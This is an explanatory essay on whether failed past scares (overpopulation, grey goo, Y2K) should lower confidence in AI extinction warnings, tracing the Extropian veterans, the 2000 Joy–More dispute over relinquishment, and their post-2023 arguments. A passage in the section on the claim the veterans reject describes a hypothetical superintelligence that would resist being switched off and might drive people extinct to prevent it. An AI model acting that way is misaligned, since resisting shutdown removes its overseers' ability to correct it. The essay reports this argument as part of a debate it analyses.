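# Past technology scares as a reference class for AI risk: the Extropian veterans' argument and its critics

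## Who the Extropians were and what a reference class is

The Extropians were a circle of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human life and intelligence beyond their present limits. They gathered in California around *Extropy*, a magazine first published in 1988, and through the 1990s they argued on an email list about artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and how to live indefinitely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the younger people on that list, now holds that a machine far more intelligent than humans would kill everyone. Several founders and early members of the movement reject this, partly because they think earlier warnings came to nothing. People had warned of mass famine from overpopulation, of self-copying nanomachines that would consume the living world, and of computers failing everywhere on 1 January 2000. The veterans argue that the failure of those warnings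 is a reason to give less credence to the one about AI.

### The magazine, the institute and the list

The Extropians took their name from "extropy", the opposite of entropy, which is the tendency of things to run down. *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) defines extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to Los Angeles for his doctorate, edited the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Bell, who wrote as T.O. Morrow. They printed 50 copies of the first issue, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a profile by an AI researcher who knew some of the members. The magazine later grew to several thousand subscribers. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine, lists 17 issues up to 1996, with the roboticist Hans Moravec and the cryptographer Hal Finney among the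 contributors.

More and Bell founded Extropy Institute in 1990. *The Subculture*, a history of the group, names the futurist FM-2030 as the third founding member and describes the institute as a small educational non-profit that published a newsletter, held conferences and hosted an email list. The list, which opened in 1991, mattered most. When McClellan (1995) profiled the group for the *Observer* in *The Tomorrow People*, the institute was an office upstairs in More's apartment, with about 360 paying members and another 500 people reading the list.

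Those numbers are tiny for a movement whose members later shaped much of the argument about AI. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, More recalled that two graduate students with no money had started the institute, and he named Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the participants. Bostrom later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the danger of advanced AI to a wide public. Leading voices both for and against the warning came from the list, so the present dispute is partly between old acquaintances.

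The institute closed in 2006, when its board declared the mission "essentially completed". A sister organisation carried on. It began in 1998 as the World Transhumanist Association and took the name Humanity+ in 2008, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*.

Most members were also libertarians. Goertzel thought the Extropians differed from other futurists in combining radical technological optimism with a wish to abolish most or all of government. Their politics matter here because the people who issued the major warnings of the period usually asked for large-scale government action, and the Extropians disliked both the forecasts and the proposed remedies.

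### A movement against the Malthusians

The forecasts they had in mind go back to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows by multiplication and food only by addition, so population growth always ends in hunger. Two books revived the idea while the first Extropians were growing up. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast famines that would kill hundreds of millions. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome, used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In the model's standard run, growth ended in collapse before 2100.

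More told McClellan that the Britain of his youth had been miserable and that "everyone thought the world was going to end". He said environmental activists often exaggerated visions of doom on purpose, but that people who plan to live for centuries have every reason to look after the planet. At a members' meeting McClellan attended, the group discussed a cable news programme that would report new genes and faster chips instead of what they called the "disasturbation" of ordinary news.

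More kept to the theme in *Limits of Limits to Growth*, an April 2024 essay that examines the 1972 model at length and argues that nearly every trend has run opposite to its projections. He objects just as strongly to the policies the modellers said would avert collapse, all of which, he writes, require coercion and central control. The essay covers food, metals and pollution but does not mention AI. It is good evidence of how More thinks about failed forecasts in general, but it does not argue that AI warnings belong in the same class.

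The Extropians treated optimism almost as an article of faith. *Extropianism* (Munafo, 2025), a sympathiser's personal page, lists "dynamic optimism" as one of the five principles that members memorised by acronym. Critics can argue that people who have adopted optimism as a principle may dismiss a true warning as readily as a false one. That is some reason for caution about the veterans' judgment, but it has no bearing on whether their argument is sound, just as a gloomy temperament would have no bearing on whether Yudkowsky's is.

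Munafo sees the whole movement as a response to the "doomsayers" of the 1960s and 1970s, who he says all failed to foresee technological progress. If he is right, this explanation fits AI badly, because Ehrlich feared that technology would fall short of what people needed, whereas Yudkowsky fears that it will advance very far. Munafo's list of failed predictions also includes the expectation that American air pollution would keep rising, but he explains that public anger at the pollution led to regulation and new technology that brought it down. A list of scares that did not come true can therefore include both dangers that never existed and real dangers that people dealt with.

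### The people who recur

- Max More co-founded the magazine and the institute, ran the cryonics organisation Alcor for a decade, and devised the Proactionary Principle, a rule for weighing new technologies that starts from a presumption in favour of the freedom to innovate. He now writes a newsletter, which Reletter's *Extropic Thoughts* lists with the description "against fearmongering".
- Natasha Vita-More, an artist and designer, is married to More. The writer R.U. Sirius, in an interview for Reason's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About Transhumanism and the Singularity…*, credited the two of them with making transhumanism an organised movement.
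- Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who worked for many years at Oxford, was a regular on the list. He is the least settled of the group on AI: Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) places him in the middle, as someone who takes the risks to be real but thinks layers of imperfect safeguards might be enough.
- Giulio Prisco is an Italian writer and transhumanist who has published on the movement's history.
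- Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, made his name outside the movement and is better described as an ally. He and More both appear as keynote speakers in the programme of a 2004 online summit that Humanity+ preserves.

Yudkowsky's views changed a great deal. In 2000 Goertzel described him as one of the more interesting young Extropians, impatient to build what Yudkowsky called a "seed AI", a fairly simple program that would rewrite its own code to become more and more intelligent until it could solve humanity's other problems. Discussions on a list he ran led him and others to set up the Singularity Institute to pursue the project. He later came to think that such a machine would be lethal unless its makers first worked out how to give it the right goals, and later still that they were nowhere near doing so.

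On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky debated AI risk online with More, Vita-More and Sandberg. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer openly sides with the transhumanists, reports that the participants had been discussing the same issues since the late 1990s. Yudkowsky, once an evangelist for superintelligence, now defended the claim in the title of his 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. More replied that ageing is already killing every person alive and that advanced AI could help to stop it.

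### The claim the veterans reject

"AI doom" is a label, used mostly by critics, for the claim that advanced AI will probably cause human extinction. People who believe this reason roughly as follows. AI companies are trying to build a superintelligence, a machine that outperforms people at practically every kind of thinking. Their training methods produce what Yudkowsky calls a black box, a system whose inner workings nobody can inspect well enough to know what it is aiming at. If its aims differ from ours, it could kill us without hating us, because it could have other uses for the atoms we are made of. People also couldn't count on correcting the mistake afterwards. Brennan writes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that people can switch off an ordinary faulty program and debug it, but an AI of this kind would not want to be switched off and might drive people extinct to prevent it.

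Yudkowsky's claim is conditional on someone building a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding. He adds that somebody will build one unless governments prevent it, which is why he wants them to.

The argument was already years old when events in 2023 put it prominently in the news and brought it up at White House press briefings. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks, published an open letter that called for laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* that the letter didn't go far enough. He wanted an international ban on large training runs, and he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. At the end of May the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of leading laboratories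 signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 350 others also signed, according to an account quoted by a forum user in *williamkiely's shortform*. Journalists had already asked about extinction at a White House briefing that spring, and according to the newsletter *AI #14*, nobody laughed when one asked again after the statement.

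More published "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity" within weeks. The futurist David Wood replied on 23 June in *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023), accusing More of seeing only two choices, stopping AI or rushing ahead. More objected in a comment below the piece that he had proposed holding AI companies liable for harm, and that he opposed regulation by a central department of AI. He added that his list of obstacles to disaster concerned only the doom scenario that "some voices are loudly proclaiming", and he agreed with Wood that AI carries other risks that call for a different kind of assessment.

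A similar gap separates Yudkowsky from the signatories of May 2023. The sentence they signed treats extinction as a risk that deserves priority, and a person can sign it while thinking extinction unlikely. Evidence strong enough to refute "AI will probably kill everyone" might barely weaken "there is a one in twenty chance that it will".

### Reference classes

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely something is in a new case. The base rate is the share of those cases with a given outcome. Taking the outside view means judging the new case by this record, while taking the inside view means working through the new case's own mechanism. The last two terms come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on why people often underestimate how long their projects take.

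Suppose a homeowner wants to add a room to her house. Her builder promises to finish in twelve weeks, allowing two for the groundwork, three for the walls, two for the roof, two for wiring and plumbing, and three for the finishing. That is an inside view, and each item in it may be sensible. She then asks twenty neighbours who have built similar rooms. Fifteen of them finished late, a base rate of 75 percent, and the typical job took 50 percent longer than promised. On the outside view, she should expect to wait about eighteen weeks. The second estimate is usually better because the builder's plan covers only the steps he can name, while the neighbours' experience also includes unplanned delays such as rain, a lost permit or a plumber's illness.

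But five of the twenty neighbours used the same builder as the homeowner, and four of those five finished on time. Her room will probably be late if she goes by all twenty neighbours and on time if she goes by those five, though five cases are not many. Philosophers call this the reference class problem: every case belongs to many classes at once, the classes have different base rates, and the record alone does not settle which one to use. If she also learns that a stream runs under her garden and nobody else's, the neighbours' record is still a reasonable place to start, but she has good reason to move away from it. Suppose, too, that one neighbour finished on time only because a surveyor warned her about her permit and she applied for it early. The homeowner would be wrong to count that job as proof that surveyors worry too much.

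In the argument about AI, the cases in the reference class are warnings, and the outcome to count is whether the predicted disaster happened. A veteran who points to Ehrlich or Y2K takes the outside view. Yudkowsky takes the inside view when he explains why a machine with the wrong aims would not let people switch it off. The camps don't split neatly between the two views, since More's list of obstacles is also an inside-view argument. Wood replied with another, that AI could go wrong in many separate ways whose probabilities add up.

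An issue of the newsletter Pessimists Archive makes the bluntest version of the comparison. It says that Yudkowsky, like Ehrlich, will keep predicting the end whatever happens, and it asks for the latest date at which Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong. That question is fair to Ehrlich, whose forecasts had dates, but it works less well against Yudkowsky's claim, which is about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence. Until someone does, Yudkowsky and his critics both expect each year to pass without an extinction, so those years can't show who is right. Any evidence against him from the past has to come from the record of other people's warnings.

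The question is whether those failed scares should lower our probability of an AI catastrophe and, more importantly, by how much. Someone who lowered her estimate from 50 percent to 30 after studying the record would have conceded a good deal to the veterans, but she would still have reason to support most of what Yudkowsky asks for. His proposals would look absurd only if her estimate fell to a small fraction of one percent.

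## Grey goo and the 2000 dispute over giving up dangerous technologies

Grey goo resembles AI doom more closely than any other past warning that people now compare with it. In both, someone builds a new kind of machine, it escapes control, and everything dies. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who described the danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986), wrote the book to promote molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building things by placing individual molecules. He expected it to bring cheap goods and cures for almost every disease, and many Extropians shared his hopes. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy asked the world to give up nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics, and Max More answered him within two months.

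### How one machine becomes billions

Drexler's basic device is the assembler, a box smaller than a living cell with a robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring molecules to the arm, which moves each one into place so that a chemical reaction bonds it there. A long coded molecule controls the arm's movements, as a punched tape would. If the tape describes the whole machine, the assembler becomes part of a replicator, a machine that copies itself.

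*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's arithmetic. He allows a generous billion atoms for the whole replicator and supposes that it places a million atoms a second. One copy then takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium needs. Because the copies also make copies, the number doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, 36 doublings have turned one machine into 2^36, or about 69 billion, whereas the first machine working alone would have made only 36 copies.

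Sixty-nine billion replicators would weigh only about a milligram, assuming they consist mostly of carbon. Eight hours later they would weigh a ton, and roughly thirty hours after the start they would weigh as much as every living thing on Earth. The last doubling, from half that mass to all of it, would take the same 1,000 seconds as the first, so anyone who waited for the problem to look serious would have very little time to act.

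Drexler's example takes place in a bottle of chemicals, where growth has to stop when the chemicals run out. Grey goo requires the further assumption that the machines can use whatever they find outdoors as raw material. Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that would outcompete real ones, spread like pollen on the wind and reduce the living world to dust within days, but the doubling calculation does not show that this is likely. In another of his designs, which Freitas and Merkle also describe, the replicators absorb the materials they need from a special chemical bath, so a machine that escaped would have no supply of them.

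In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo doubts that even the tame version is possible. He points out that bacteria depend on the food web around them, and suggests that the simplest truly self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows slowly. He also thinks there may be no arrangement of, say, ten million carbon atoms that could copy itself in practice.

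### What the doubling leaves out

In April 2000 Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to calculate how fast grey goo could spread. His paper, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas 2000), starts with a more frightening machine than Drexler's. It has 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds, and its descendants could consume the living world in about two hours if nothing slowed them down. Freitas then works out what would slow them down.

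Distance is one obstacle for tiny machines that drift on the wind. They travel at about ten metres a second, so they would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point. If someone released them at a million evenly spaced points, they would need only 40 minutes. Distance therefore gives much better protection against a laboratory accident than against an attack.

The machines might also run short of sulphur. The designs that existed in 2000 called for at least 3.6 percent sulphur by weight, whereas living matter contains about 0.2 percent, and waiting for enough sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long. Energy might run short as well, because diamond-like machines hold more energy than the plants they would consume. Freitas thinks some of the plants' carbon might therefore go into the air as carbon dioxide instead of into new machines, though the plants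 would still die.

He considers waste heat a tighter limit. Building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 million joules, and in his model the planet gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, which it does faster as it gets hotter. The shortest possible time for the last doubling is

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

where E is the waste heat from that doubling, R is the Earth's radius, T is the surface temperature, S is the power arriving from the Sun, σ is a physical constant and ε measures how well the surface radiates. With about 5 × 10^15 kilograms of living matter to convert, E comes to about 5 × 10^23 joules. At an average surface temperature of 27°C, the part in brackets comes to about 5 × 10^16 watts. The last doubling then takes about ten million seconds, or nearly four months, however fast each machine could work on its own. During this stage each doubling takes half as long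 as the one that follows it, so the whole heat-limited stage lasts about seven months.

A slower goo that warmed the planet by only 4°C, which Freitas takes to be roughly the threshold for detecting it immediately from the climate, would need about 20 months. Neither figure is a minimum, because the formula allows a last doubling of about sixteen days if the machines continued until the surface reached 100°C, when the water in their food would boil. The calculation therefore lengthens Drexler's estimate from days to weeks or months for machines that waste energy at the assumed rate, but it does not show that they would fail.

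Freitas thought such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident, and he expected careful monitoring to reveal them early enough for people to destroy them. But he called for an immediate international moratorium on building self-copying machines that forage for themselves, for satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots, and for a long research programme on defences.

Some Extropians were less reassured than Freitas. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked him on the Extropians list for putting numbers into the debate but objected to how he used them. Plants release only about 38 million joules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, so Finney argued that Freitas was assuming advanced nanotechnology would be less efficient than grass. At 10 million joules per kilogram, Freitas's seven months would shrink to about three weeks. The defence Freitas sketched would need about 10^21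 microscopic robots to inspect every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year. Finney considered the matter unsettled, and thought grey goo could have wiped out the world ten times over before anyone built such a defence.

Yudkowsky (2000) agreed with him the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, asking how anyone could expect to win such a contest in the physical world when people can't reliably protect their own computers. He still opposed the proposed moratorium because it might cause a media storm and lead to a ban on all nanotechnology, and he thought voluntary guidelines would be enough for the time being. In 2023, by contrast, he called for an international ban on large AI training runs.

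### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, because he had co-founded Sun Microsystems, was its chief scientist, and had written software that helped to build the internet. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) dates his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil and heard him argue that people would merge with robots. Physicists had earlier persuaded Joy that nanotechnology might never work, but he changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when one of them told him that electronic circuits made of single molecules had become practical. He now thought that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years and that intelligent robots were possible by 2030.

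His argument depends on a comparison with 20th-century weapons. A country that wanted an atomic bomb needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons usually took large programmes too. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need no large facilities or rare materials. Knowledge would be enough, so a small group could do damage that only governments could do before. Companies were also developing all three technologies for profit, which made them harder to monitor than military research.

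Joy worried most that the products of the new technologies could copy themselves. He writes that a bomb goes off only once, while one robot can become many. He had spent much of his career on computer networks, where runaway copying can at worst disable machines or bring down the network. He feared that with the new technologies, the same kind of failure would cause damage in the physical world.

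Joy rejected Drexler's proposed defence, a shield of protective nanomachines that would act as an immune system for all living things, because he feared it might attack what it was supposed to protect. He also rejected moving into space, because it would abandon most people on Earth. That left relinquishment, which he described as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

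He wanted an inspection system like the one for biological weapons, but far larger and covering computer networks as well as physical sites. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even at high personal cost. He admitted that people would strongly resist the loss of privacy and commercial secrecy. He did not say which research would have to stop, so it is hard to tell whether he wanted to forbid a few especially dangerous machines or close whole fields.

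His model was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The precedent is less encouraging than he suggests, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. But it doesn't do much to support his opponents' case either, because the disaster one might expect from such one-sided restraint did not follow.

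### More's reply

More replied on 7 May 2000 with Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He was annoyed that Joy had frightened the public without reading the people who had studied these dangers for years, and he accused Joy of "unbalanced fear-mongering". He argued first that relinquishment cannot work and then that it would be wrong.

Giving up dangerous technologies is a utopian fantasy, he writes, because six billion people will not agree to it, and forcing them to comply would create a dystopia. Somebody will always want these technologies for cures, wealth or military strength. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, so they had little hope of controlling every company and hidden group that might work on nanotechnology.

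The nuclear example only partly supports More. About eight of the world's nearly 200 countries had nuclear weapons in 2000. Controls had not prevented the spread, but they had probably slowed it a good deal, and a delay can be useful if people use the time to prepare. More's argument is therefore stronger against someone who expects a ban to last forever than against someone who hopes it will last twenty years.

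More next argued that a partial ban would be worse than none. If only careful people stopped, reckless people would end up with the most advanced technology and nobody else could defend against it. He therefore wanted open societies to speed up and put more work into defences. Freitas and Merkle later similarly argued that attempts to block nanotechnology would fail and would mainly hold back the responsible groups who might build protection against it.

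This assumes that faster progress helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Joy doubted that, and six days after More's essay Finney gave a reason for doubt, which was that the robots needed to guard every cell on Earth would be far more sophisticated than the ones they were guarding against. If the dangerous machine is much easier to build than the defence, faster progress may just bring the dangerous machine sooner.

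More compares Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the 17th-century argument that one should believe in God because belief costs little and might bring an eternity in heaven, whereas disbelief gains little and risks an eternity in hell. Joy, he says, loads the dice in the same way by assuming that relinquishment costs little and would greatly reduce the risk of extinction. The reasoning can be put in symbols. Let p be the chance of extinction if the work continues, q the chance if people try to relinquish it, L the loss if humanity dies out, and C the cost of going without the technologies. Relinquishment is worth it if

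(p − q) × L > C

Max More disputes the values of q and C. He thinks global relinquishment has practically no chance of succeeding and that a partial attempt would make disaster more likely, which would make q larger than p and the left side negative. He also thinks C is enormous, but neither point shows that p is small.

The comparison with Pascal is unfair to Joy in one respect, because Joy wasn't relying on a tiny probability. Pascal's argument is notorious because it seems to work however unlikely God's existence may be, provided the reward is infinite. Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity only a better than even chance of surviving. Those numbers are guesses, but if they are anywhere near right, the risk is worth taking seriously even if the stakes are finite.

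More thinks C is enormous because people die while technologies are delayed. Billions were suffering from diseases that genetics and nanotechnology might cure, and he describes ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that people have learned to put up with. This is a serious point, and Joy gives it too little room in his essay. But whether it outweighs a risk of extinction depends on how much one values the people who would never be born if everybody died at once, and on whether the technologies deliver. They have not stopped ageing in the 26 years since, so the benefits More was counting on remain about as hypothetical as the machines Joy feared.

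More also objected to relinquishment because of his values. He wrote that even if it improved the odds of survival, it would not necessarily be the most ethical choice for people who value the free search for knowledge and progress. He thought Joy cared about safety and caution above all, while he cared more about overcoming human limits. Evidence about risk could not answer this objection, and someone who shares Joy's values could accept every fact in More's essay about the difficulty of a ban and still want to try one.

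More conceded a good deal about the danger itself. He thought genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, and he called for more thought about "means of limiting runaway independent superintelligent AI". He noted that this danger had received less attention than nanotechnology, perhaps because AI seemed to get further away with every step towards it. He wrote that transhumanists had already addressed the possibility of an "unfriendly" AI that improved itself explosively, and had to keep doing so. He proposed that people merge with the technology gradually, so that there would be no separate race of machines to fight.

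In this essay, More therefore attacked Joy's remedy. He did not call the danger imaginary or cite past scares that had come to nothing, although Y2K had passed without a computer catastrophe only four months earlier and would have been an easy example.

### Kurzweil's narrower ban

More's (2000) press release of 18 May, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, presented Kurzweil and Natasha Vita-More as joining the rebuttal. Kurzweil's position was closer to Joy's than that suggests. In *Promise and Peril*, published that October, Kurzweil (2000) says he shared Joy's concern about self-replicating technologies and often ended up defending him against people who thought such machines were impossible. Kurzweil and Joy disagreed about how much technology to give up.

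Kurzweil thought it hopeless to abandon nanotechnology as a field, because many separate projects were leading to it as part of a general trend towards smaller devices. He argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave it to terrorists and other irresponsible people. He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, in which engineers give up particular designs. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, was proposing a guideline against machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Kurzweil also mentioned a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. In the "broadcast architecture" devised by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, a machine has to get its instructions from a secure central computer and stops copying itself if the signal stops.

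Another safeguard, which More credits to Drexler, is to make the machine depend on an ingredient that it cannot find in nature. Freitas and Merkle say the two safeguards remove almost any possibility that a replicator could multiply outside a highly artificial setting. These safeguards protect against accidents, but someone who wants to cause harm can leave them out. More had already made this objection in May, when he credited Kurzweil with the fine-grained approach and warned that less cautious developers would refuse even that.

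For the people who refused, Kurzweil wanted regulation, police surveillance and defensive technology. He was reassured by the history of computer viruses, which had also alarmed people at first. Protective software had evolved in response, and he put the damage at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers. He admitted that computer viruses do not usually kill anyone, but he expected a far stronger effort against something that did.

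The example is less reassuring than he makes it sound, because people learned to fight computer viruses by being attacked many times and repairing the damage. If the first serious attack destroyed the living world, nobody would be left to learn from it.

### An argument from failed forecasts

Brown and Duguid (2001), writing from outside the Extropian circle, used old predictions to argue against Joy. *Don't Count Society Out* compares his essay with past forecasts about nuclear energy. In 1940 the physicist R.M. Langer expected uranium to heat homes and power cars within his lifetime. In 1974 experts predicted that the United States would have 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it ended up with about 100.

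Brown and Duguid conclude that forecasters go wrong when they follow a technology in isolation and ignore social limits on it, such as rising costs, objections from neighbours and government intervention. They argue that Joy saw no limits because he was looking for them in the technology itself. Their recent example is genetically modified food, where companies that had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s soon faced boycotts, lawsuits and rejected crops.

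This is much closer to an outside view than anything in More's reply. But most of their examples are failed promises, which don't directly show that warnings fail too. They suggest that new machines often arrive late or not at all, which would reduce the danger from them only until they arrive. And society slows technology down largely because some people are worried enough to push for it.

One of their examples is also out of date. They include computers that can handle ordinary human language among the things that were always said to be coming soon. Such computers are now in everyday use, so a forecast that looked like a failure in 2001 has since come true, though later than expected.

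### What happened to the assembler

Hughes (2007) reports in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that Joy's essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had been discussing for decades. One of these groups, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. But in 2001 the United States launched a multi-billion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative, and Europe and Asia began similar efforts, according to a later edition of *Engines of Creation*.

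Max More was right that the world would not give up nanotechnology. But hardly any government tried to, so nobody found out whether a partial ban would have helped the worst people, as he feared.

In Britain, comments by the Prince of Wales in 2003 led to newspaper headlines about grey goo, as a member of an official inquiry into nanotechnology recalled in Physics World. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many participants at a workshop where the inquiry consulted scientists thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) called visions of grey goo "probably wide of the mark".

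The inquiry's final report, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), focused mostly on the health and environmental effects of particles so small that they may behave in unfamiliar ways. The Register's *Scientists call for nanotech caution* (2004) reported that a grey goo apocalypse was unlikely, and that the inquiry wanted safety tests for nanoparticles and a ban on producing free ones until scientists knew more. The experts had set aside grey goo but still asked for regulation because they thought a smaller danger was real.

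Drexler had revised his own view the month before. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing things molecule by molecule doesn't require free-living replicators. The nanomachines can sit in fixed positions inside a factory, unable to move about or feed on natural materials. The factory can still make parts for another factory, so production can grow very fast, but only while people supply materials and instructions. A replicator that could live in the wild would be harder to design and less efficient at manufacturing.

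The Institute of Physics announced this under the title *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), so journalists could easily take it for a retraction. According to the announcement, however, the laws of physics allow runaway replicators, and Drexler and Phoenix still wanted a ban on building anything like them. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complains that the scare distracted people from more serious questions, including competition between countries.

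By 2026 nobody had built a general-purpose molecular assembler. Three chemists shared a Nobel Prize in 2016 for making molecules that work as simple motors and switches, but these molecules do not gather their own materials and build copies of themselves. Much of the money for nanotechnology has gone into new materials and smaller electronics, which do not require assemblers.

### Failed or untested

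Suppose a father tells his daughter that the ice on a pond is too thin to hold her. He is wrong if she walks across safely, but if she stays home until the ice melts, the fact that she never fell in doesn't show whether he was right.

The central warning about grey goo is like the second case, because it is about what would happen if someone built a machine that could feed outdoors and copy itself within minutes, and nobody has built one. Other claims have fared worse. Joy thought in 2000 that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not happened by 2020. Drexler had been the best-known supporter of the belief that molecular manufacturing would require dangerous replicators, but he later argued against it.

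Grey goo is not a danger that people averted, either. The Foresight Institute drew up guidelines, but there is no sign that they stopped anyone, since nobody knew how to build the machine. If Szabo and the scientists at the 2003 workshop are right that the machine is impossible, the warning was a false alarm. But they reached that view by thinking about the chemistry of this one machine. That is an inside view, and it is not evidence about whether warnings in general tend to be wrong. Freitas and Drexler, who had studied the machine in most detail, also disagreed with them and thought it possible in principle.

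Critics can fairly conclude from the grey goo case that people who worry about hypothetical machines may expect them too soon, which is a reason to distrust their predicted dates. How much the case should reduce confidence in the rest of the warning depends on how one counts a warning that was never tested. It would be a mistake to count it as a simple failure.

Joy's essay is also hard to classify as a failed scare because one of his three technologies was robotics, and he feared that machines more intelligent than people would replace them. That is very close to the warning about AI now in dispute, and the date he gave for such machines, 2030, has not arrived. Citing the whole essay as a past failure to cast doubt on warnings about AI therefore assumes that one of those warnings has already failed.

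## The veterans' case against AI extinction warnings since 2023

When Max More answered Bill Joy in 2000, he attacked Joy's remedy but conceded much of the danger. By the spring of 2023 he was attacking warnings about AI as well, partly because people have predicted disasters for centuries and kept being wrong. His full argument is spread across several essays. The bluntest comparisons with past scares come from allies outside the Extropian movement.

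### What the veterans say about failed disasters

More wrote "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress" soon after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter asking AI laboratories to pause. Lincoln Cannon, a fellow transhumanist who is more worried about AI than More is, summarises the article in *AI Apocalypse* (Cannon, 2023). According to Cannon, More observes that people have long predicted global disasters from volcanic eruptions, earthquakes, overpopulation and climate, and have consistently been wrong. More adds that humans like to fantasise about the apocalypse, which sells books and films, and concludes that we should be sceptical of apocalyptic claims and ask for strong evidence before we take them seriously.

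This is the veterans' most direct use of failed forecasts against AI doom. The list is mixed, since volcanoes and earthquakes are not technologies, and it is too early to count the gravest climate forecasts as failures. But More draws only the mild conclusion that a claim about the end of the world should come with good evidence, which doesn't require a perfect list.

A year later More went into much more detail in *Limits of Limits to Growth*. Besides Malthus, Ehrlich and the Club of Rome's report, he names Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), a book about the dangers of pesticides. He ends with two religious cases: the Millerites, who expected Christ to return in the 1840s, and Harold Camping, a Californian preacher who predicted Judgment Day for September 1994, then for October, and later for 2011. More also explains how he thinks forecasts of collapse go wrong.

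One error was to treat resources as a fixed stock. Dennis Meadows, who led the 1972 report, estimated that the world would run out of aluminium in 49 years. He counted known reserves of high-grade ore, although aluminium is the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust and poorer ores are far more plentiful. As a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and people look for new deposits, recycle more and find substitutes.

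Another error was that population, capital and pollution grew exponentially in the model, while the technology for dealing with them improved only in occasional steps, if at all. The results also depended heavily on the starting assumptions. More cites two mathematicians who found that changing three parameters by 10 percent each in 1975 was enough to prevent the population collapse. When a team at Sussex University ran the models from 1850 to 1900, the models produced collapses that never happened.

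Finally, the forecasters didn't learn from their failure. They claimed in 1992 that they had been right about everything except the dates. More compares them to someone who predicts a snowstorm for tomorrow and asks for credit when it arrives four months later.

More also thinks false alarms do harm, because they distract from real problems such as poverty and curable disease, and because the remedies make people poorer. He blames *Silent Spring* for the DDT ban and so for a great many deaths. That example is weaker than he suggests, because the 1972 American ban still let health authorities use DDT against disease.

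The economist Robin Hanson, whom More named as a fellow Extropian in his comment on Roots of Progress, reaches a similar view of AI, but he argues from economics rather than from a list of failed forecasts. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson attributes fear of AI partly to prejudice against "a metal mind" and partly to a fear of change that grows where we lack knowledge.

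Neither Cannon's summary nor More's 2024 essay mentions Y2K or grey goo. Adding those two cases to the list may improve the veterans' argument, but it also extends it.

### The argument step by step

Put together and stated as strongly as possible, the argument from past scares runs like this:

1. People repeatedly and confidently predict that some new development will lead to catastrophe.
2. Their predictions have features in common. They extend a trend or a mechanism a long way, leave out how people would adapt, and call for urgent action.
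3. The predicted catastrophes have not happened.
4. The prediction that AI will probably cause human extinction has the same features.
5. It therefore deserves little credence, unless its supporters have much better evidence than earlier alarmists had.
6. Governments should therefore not take drastic measures because of it.

The third step is a historical claim, so it depends on the individual cases. The argument depends most on the fourth step, because a record of failed warnings is weak evidence about AI unless the new warning resembles the old ones in relevant ways.

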